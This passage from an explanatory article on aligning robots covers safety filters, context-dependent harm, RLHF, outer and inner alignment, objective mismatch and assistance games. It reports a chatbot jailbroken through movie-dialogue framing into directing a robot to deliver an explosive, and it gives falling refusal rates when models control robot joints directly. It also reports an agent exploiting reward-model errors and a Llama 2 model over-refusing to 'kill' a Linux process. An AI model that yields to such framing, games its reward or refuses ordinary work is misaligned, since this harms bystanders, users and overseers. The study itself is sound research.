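where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\gamma$ sets how fast the robot may approach the boundary. Suppose a gripper must stay 0.5 m from a person, so $h$ is the distance minus 0.5, and $\gamma$ is 1 per second. At 0.7 m, the gripper may approach at no more than 0.2 m/s, whatever speed the policy asks for. As it gets closer it has to slow down further, and it never crosses the boundary if the person stays still.

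*VLSA* (2025) argues for adding a filter to VLAs because reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and doesn't enforce it at run time. *VLSA* reports that its filter improved obstacle avoidance by 59% and task success by 17%. Task success may have risen because collisions had been causing attempts to fail. A filter therefore doesn't have to make a robot less useful, at least when the main danger is collision.

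Distance limits help much less when the task requires contact, as when a care robot washes someone's arm. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of robot manipulation, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) find weak formal support for long tasks that involve contact. They also find limited evidence for safety methods that shape the policy itself, a group that includes SafeVLA.

### When harm depends on context

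Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford argue in *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026) that the alignment methods developed for chatbots do not carry over to robots, and call for layered safeguards that take account of context. Penn Engineering summarises the argument in *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). A chatbot can treat a request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous whoever makes it. A robot that pours hot water into a mug is useful, but the same movement is harmful if someone's hand is in the way. The request and the motor commands can be identical in both cases, so a robot that has only learned which requests to refuse can't tell them apart.

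The contrast is slightly overstated, because a chatbot's answer about drug doses can also be helpful or harmful depending on who is asking. But a robot's context can change after it has accepted the request. For example, a child may reach for the mug while the robot is pouring.

Chatbot training can also fail on requests that are harmful in any context. Penn Engineering describes how researchers persuaded a chatbot controlling a robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting their instructions as movie dialogue. Even without such tricks, models refuse less often when they control the robot more directly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that, in simulated tests, seven leading models together refused 73% of harmful robot instructions when given them as text requests, 25% when they had to write a control program, and 18% to 19% when they commanded the arm's position or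 joints directly.

Robey and colleagues recommend three lines of defence: explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that shows which actions are safe in which situations. They think older robots could often rely on shutting down at a preset limit because their surroundings were predictable enough for engineers to anticipate most risks.

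Fixed constraints have serious difficulty with exceptions. A rule against bringing hot liquid within 30 cm of a hand would prevent a scald, but it would also stop the robot from handing anyone a cup of coffee. An exception for people who are ready to take the cup would need further exceptions for small children and for anyone about to fall asleep. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the common-sense constraints of working around people as "innumerable". With SafeVLA's cost functions, any exception that nobody has written down either permits an injury or forbids something useful.

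*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) makes the same point about temporal logic and control barrier functions, which can provably enforce a specification but need an expert to provide a complete one in advance. In the paper's example, a distance filter treats a wet-floor sign as a small obstacle to steer around, although the sign means that the floor nearby may be slippery. The paper concludes that the robot has to reason about such contexts when it encounters them.

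A VLM could read the sign and mark the wet area, and a filter could then keep the robot out of it. The proof would still hold for the marked area, but the robot's safety would also depend on the VLM's learned judgement, which has no proof. Suppose the robot meets one hazard on every trip, the VLM misses 5% of them, and 2% of the missed hazards lead to an injury. The risk of injury per trip is then $0.05\times0.02=0.1\%$, which equals the delivery robot's entire limit even if the filter works perfectly.

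## When the alignment task can be divided into parts

RLHF already divides the alignment task in two. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the two parts as learning what to achieve, through the reward model, and learning how to achieve it, through reinforcement learning.

This division assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it, as it is for the owner of the bag of chips. In principle, engineers can then switch to a better training algorithm without asking for new judgements. They can also tell whether a failure comes from the reward model or from the training. If the reward model scores a squeeze above an edge grasp, it is wrong. If it scores the squeeze lower and the trained robot squeezes anyway, the training is at fault. Leike and colleagues call this second failure a reward-result gap. Its causes include rewards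 that come too rarely and a robot that never tried the better grasp.

### What makes a good division

*My decomposition of the alignment problem*, an exploratory essay, explains why dividing a problem saves work. Suppose engineers have 100 candidate reward models and 100 candidate ways to train a policy. They have 200 candidates to test if they can choose each separately, but 10,000 combinations if the best training method depends on the reward model. Whether the choices are independent depends on the problem, so engineers can't make them independent just by treating them as separate parts.

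A good division needs parts that people can solve and test separately, a clear interface between them, and solutions that still work when combined. Motor control comes close to meeting these conditions. A policy outputs a target position for the gripper, and a controller moves the gripper there. An engineer can test the controller on arbitrary positions without knowing whether the robot will pick up chips or a cup. The interface is a list of coordinates, and sensors can confirm that the gripper reached them. The combination works as long as the policy requires only movements in the range that the engineer tested.

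RLHF also has a simple interface, since the reward model passes on one number at a time. But people can check that number only by collecting more human judgements, and the parts may not work in new combinations. In an Atari experiment reported by Leike and colleagues, researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. During training, the reward model's score rose while the real game score collapsed, because the new agent had found mistakes in the reward model that nobody was correcting.

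Dividing the task can also leave something out. Leike and colleagues propose training AI assistants to help people evaluate work that is too complex to judge alone, with each assistant checking one aspect of it. For a robot, one assistant might look for broken chips and another for dirty fingers. If no assistant checks the strain on the robot's joints, the next robot can strain them without penalty. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the assistants' mistakes would accumulate from one generation of agents to the next.

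### Three ways to divide the whole task

A common proposal is to divide the alignment task into two parts, defining the behaviour people want and then optimising for it. RLHF is a version of this that learns the definition from people's choices.

Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 work on RLHF, proposed a narrower target in a 2018 essay. He called an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what the person wants, even if it fails through ignorance or lack of skill. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, said this separates motivation from competence, and argued that it isolates the urgent part of the problem. People manage to be well motivated, but nobody can write down a perfect definition of what someone else wants. A slightly wrong definition can lead to very bad results under strong optimisation, whereas Shah expected a well-meaning system to make mostly small mistakes.

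Another proposal separates outer from inner alignment. Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* quotes the researcher Evan Hubinger's definitions. Outer alignment means finding a loss or reward function such that a model optimising it would be desirable. Inner alignment means ensuring that training produces a model that optimises that function, instead of some other goal that happened to score well during training.

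The three proposals often disagree about what went wrong when a robot crushes a bag of chips:

| Why the robot squeezed the bag | Definition or optimisation | Motivation or competence | Outer or inner alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It copied operators who squeezed bags | Definition | Unclear | Outer |
| Its reward model mistook good lighting for a good grasp | Definition | Unclear | Outer |
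| Its reward model was right, but it never tried an edge grasp in training | Optimisation | Competence | Neither fits well |
| Its reward model was right, but it learned to reach for the logo, which lay near the edge of every bag in training | Optimisation | Motivation, if it has any | Inner |
| Its world model wrongly predicted that squeezing was safe | Optimisation | Competence | Neither fits well |

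The top row describes the robot that Tian and colleagues set out to align. It copied its operators accurately, so the optimisation had worked, but copying them was the wrong goal.

It is much harder to say whether a policy that turns camera images into movements was "trying" to please its user. Shah accepted that the idea of motivation makes no sense for sufficiently weak systems, and thought at the time that these probably included everything built with deep learning. The idea makes more sense for a robot whose VLM can state the user's wishes before the robot moves. But if the VLM writes "hold the edges" and a separate policy squeezes the middle, the robot as a whole has no single motivation to assess.

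### Can motivation and competence be separated?

A critic in the discussion of Christiano's essay raised a related objection. If researchers built a perfect imitation of a person who sincerely wants to help, they would have solved motivation, but they would have no general way to build that solution into a more competent system. They would have to solve competence again for this imitation. A definition of what people want, by contrast, could in theory be used in one powerful optimiser after another.

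The critic then imagined that the imitation had access to a superintelligent question-answering system and carelessly asked it a question that set off a dangerous search for an answer. Shah first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation never wanted the result. The critic replied that the combined system was no longer trying to do what its user wanted, so it looked like a failure of motivation too. Shah agreed that the combined system wasn't aligned, but thought that neither division suited a system made of several agents.

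Shah conceded the main objection, that nobody can specify the interface well enough to solve competence without knowing how motivation was solved. The hope was to solve motivation first, since it was most of the problem, and leave competence for later. That may be a reasonable priority for someone worried about human extinction, but it suits household robots less well, because a robot motivated to help can still scald someone if it misjudges the temperature of a cup of tea.

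### Turner's case against outer and inner alignment

Turner argues that dividing alignment into outer and inner problems makes it harder. Solving the outer problem would require an evaluation that stays accurate no matter how hard a very capable agent searches for errors in it. The inner problem would then require an agent that cares only about that evaluation. Such an agent would care about whole chips only as a means to a high score, so it would have a reason to exploit every error in the scoring.

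Turner instead treats reward as a way to shape an agent, so it need not describe the final goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by rewarding it for lifting its front paws. Turner also points out that people don't simply maximise the reward signals in their own brains. A soldier who dives on a grenade to save friends is acting on values that past rewards helped to form, not seeking more reward. If human values arose this way, good behaviour doesn't require an agent that exclusively pursues a perfect objective.

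The argument applies most directly to robots that search through plans for the one with the highest score, as in policy steering. A policy trained by reinforcement learning may not have a high score as its goal, but errors in the reward can still shape its behaviour. For example, Robometer's scores led Luo and colleagues' robot arm to open the wrong drawer more often.

Engineers who took Turner's advice would still need to know which rewards produce which habits, and Turner identifies predicting how training generalises as the central unsolved problem. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to insist on a perfect reward function, but it doesn't show engineers how to manage without a fairly accurate one.

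### When every part does well and the whole does not

Each part of a system can succeed by its own measure while the whole system fails. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) calls this objective mismatch. In RLHF for chatbots, engineers judge the reward model by how often it predicts people's choices, training by whether the reward rises, and the finished model by separate tests. They tend to assume that these measures improve together, but that isn't guaranteed. The paper gives the example of a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping it. Reward models can give too much credit for cautious wording, and training then pushes the chatbot toward it.

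In the chip bag example, a reward model might predict 90% of new comparisons correctly, training might raise its score every day, and the final test might count how many bags the robot lifts. All three results would look good even if most of the chips were broken. Lambert and Calandra recommend holding some parts fixed when studying another, for example by keeping the same final tests while comparing reward models. Otherwise, engineers can't tell which change affected the results.

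*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) reports objective mismatch in robot training. Robots that work around people often practise with simulated people, which researchers usually judge by how closely they resemble recorded human behaviour. In simulated highway driving and object handovers, the usual measures of resemblance did not consistently predict how well a robot performed after training. Even when the researchers knew how the people in the test would behave, training with simulated people who behaved differently could give better results. A realistic simulation may rarely produce the situations a robot most needs to practise.

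### Why errors don't simply multiply

Suppose a robot has a world model, a reward model and a policy, each right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the time. This rises to 90% if the errors always occur together and falls to 70% if no two ever occur together. With ten such parts with independent errors, all would be right only 35% of the time.

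A system can do better than the product of its parts' scores when one part makes up for another's mistake. The scores for FOREWARN's three parts on the chip bag multiply to 45%, but the robot succeeded in 70% of its trials, perhaps because a mistake about one plan did no harm when another good plan was available.

Optimisation can make the result much worse because it changes how often each part is wrong. Training favours whatever the reward model overrates, so 90% accuracy on the original sample may be a poor estimate of accuracy on the grasps that training selects.

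Suppose a robot can grasp the bag in ten ways, which makes 45 pairs to compare. One reward model reverses the order of the five worst grasps and gets everything else right. It orders 10 pairs wrongly, for an accuracy of 78%, but still gives the best grasp the highest score. Another model puts the worst grasp at the top and leaves the rest in order. It orders 9 pairs wrongly, for an accuracy of 80%, but a policy that maximises its score will choose the worst grasp.

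Research on language models supports this. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) concludes that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among the outputs that a reward model scores highest. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that ranking accuracy often correlates poorly with a language model's performance after RLHF. It introduces measures that account for how much harm each error does, and these usually correlated better, though sometimes still weakly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with two possible outputs in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

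Collecting new judgements during training helps, but it stops the two parts from being separate problems, because each round of training determines what people have to judge next.

### Assistance games: learning while acting

Some researchers think that learning what people want shouldn't be separate from acting on it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which a person and a robot share a reward that only the person initially knows. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game. If $\theta$ stands for what the person wants, $s_t$ for the situation at step $t$, and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ for the person's and the robot's actions, the robot's policy $\pi_R$ should solve

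$$\max_{\pi_R}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big]$$

where $\gamma$ gives later rewards slightly less weight. The robot can't observe $\theta$, so it has to infer it from what the person does. Asking a question can be worthwhile because the answer leads to better actions later. The robot also gains nothing by fooling the person, since its reward depends on what they really want and not on their approval.

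Suppose a kitchen robot is making a pizza for someone who will be home in 40 minutes and might want any of three toppings. The dough takes an hour, and adding the topping and baking take another 20 minutes. A robot that has to learn the whole reward before it acts waits for her and serves the pizza after 120 minutes. A robot that acts on its best guess serves it after 80 minutes, with a one in three chance of the right topping. In an assistance game, the best policy is to start the dough, which is the same for every topping, and ask her when she gets home. The right pizza is then ready after 80 minutes.

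An engineer could program this schedule by hand, but in an assistance game it follows from the objective. Standard RLHF doesn't reward the policy for leaving the choice of topping open, because its reward doesn't account for an answer that will arrive later. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and others, 2020) showed that an assistant of this kind can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning, according to *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026).

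### The cost of computing a solution

To plan this way, the robot has to consider everything it might learn and how it would respond. Even a single exchange can allow a huge number of strategies. Suppose the person has ten possible preferences and five possible actions, and the robot has five possible responses. The person's strategy assigns an action to each preference, and the robot's assigns a response to each action, so there are $5^{10}\times5^5$, or about 30 billion, pairs of strategies.

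Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient algorithms that avoid searching through every pair of strategies. Over many rounds, the person and the robot earn on average at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair would have earned. The researchers also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so particular tasks may be much easier. The guarantee assumes that the robot's behaviour doesn't change the person's later preferences, so it wouldn't cover a care home resident who gets used to having her tea brought to her.

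In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) approximately solved a much larger game. Their assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than $10^{400}$ structures. With PPO, the assistant had to learn both to guess the plan and to act on its guess from the same noisy reward. Even with several modifications to PPO, it built at most 7% of the house. The AssistanceZero algorithm trains one output of a neural network to predict the plan and uses those predictions to search for good actions. Its assistant built 27% of the house and reduced a simulated player's building actions from 200 to 158.

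So AssistanceZero made the game manageable by again separating learning from acting. But more information passes between the two parts than in RLHF. The predictor outputs a probability for each type of block at each location, and updates it as the player builds. If a player removes one block from a wall that is too tall, the assistant can infer the right height and remove the rest.

Real players rated this assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full RLHF, which they thought would be hard to apply because people can't easily judge a movement in isolation. The study shows that assistance games can work on a fairly complex task, but not that they work better than RLHF.

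### Modelling the person

An assistance game also needs a model of how people act on their preferences. In the Minecraft study, simulated players that only maximised reward predicted real players' actions poorly. Models that combined imitation of real players with planning matched people's building speed and produced better assistants.

A robot with a wrong model of the person it assists can do more harm than good. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who were still learning which options they liked. Assistance could improve their results, but a robot that assumed they already knew what they wanted could leave them worse off than having no robot.

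Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a robot can fail to take a hint. A person and a robot are stacking blocks, and the person wants shape A. The next block for shape A has to go at the side, while shape B allows a block at the side or on top. The robot starts out 25% confident in A. When the person places a block at the side, the robot reasons that someone building A would certainly do this and someone building B would do it half the time. Its confidence in A rises only to

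$$\frac{0.25\times1}{0.25\times1+0.75\times0.5}=40\%$$

The robot still expects B and finishes the wrong shape, and no other move by the person would have prevented this. A robot that expects people to choose informative actions would reason that someone who wanted B would have placed the block on top, and conclude that the person wants A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning solves a certain class of assistance games in one step, which avoids the heavy computation usually required. Other researchers have worried that this reasoning goes wrong when people aren't trying to be informative. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that even then it makes the robot more responsive to what people do.

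A more basic objection would remain even with a better model of human behaviour. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that being uncertain about which utility function a person has is different from being uncertain whether they have one. A care home resident who can't rank privacy against having help nearby may have no fixed $\theta$ for the robot to discover. RLHF has the same problem when it fits a single reward to her choices, so the objection counts against both methods and gives no reason to prefer RLHF.

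### Narrower divisions for robots

Methods for robots mostly divide the task more narrowly than these general proposals. Errors in these methods are easiest to find when engineers can check what one part passes to the next. For example, engineers can compare the outcome FOREWARN predicts with what the robot then does, but they can't tell from RAPL's list of numbers whether it leaves out the force of the grip.

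| What the method divides | What passes between the parts | Where errors can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgement into axes (FPL) | A score for each named axis | Qualities nobody named, and combinations of scores missing from the recordings |
| The task into stages (GRAPE, ROSETTA) | A cost or reward for each stage | Requirements that span several stages, such as hygiene |
| Users into groups (PREC) | Each user's group and that group's reward model | Users who fit no group, or whom the system puts in the wrong one |
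| Representation from reward (RAPL) | A list of numbers for each camera image | Features missing from the list, which the reward calculation can't recover |
| Prediction from evaluation (FOREWARN) | A predicted outcome for each plan | Predictions that are plausible but false, and details missing from the description |
| Safety from task reward (SafeVLA) | Costs for defined hazards and a limit on their total | Hazards nobody defined, and rare disasters behind an acceptable average |
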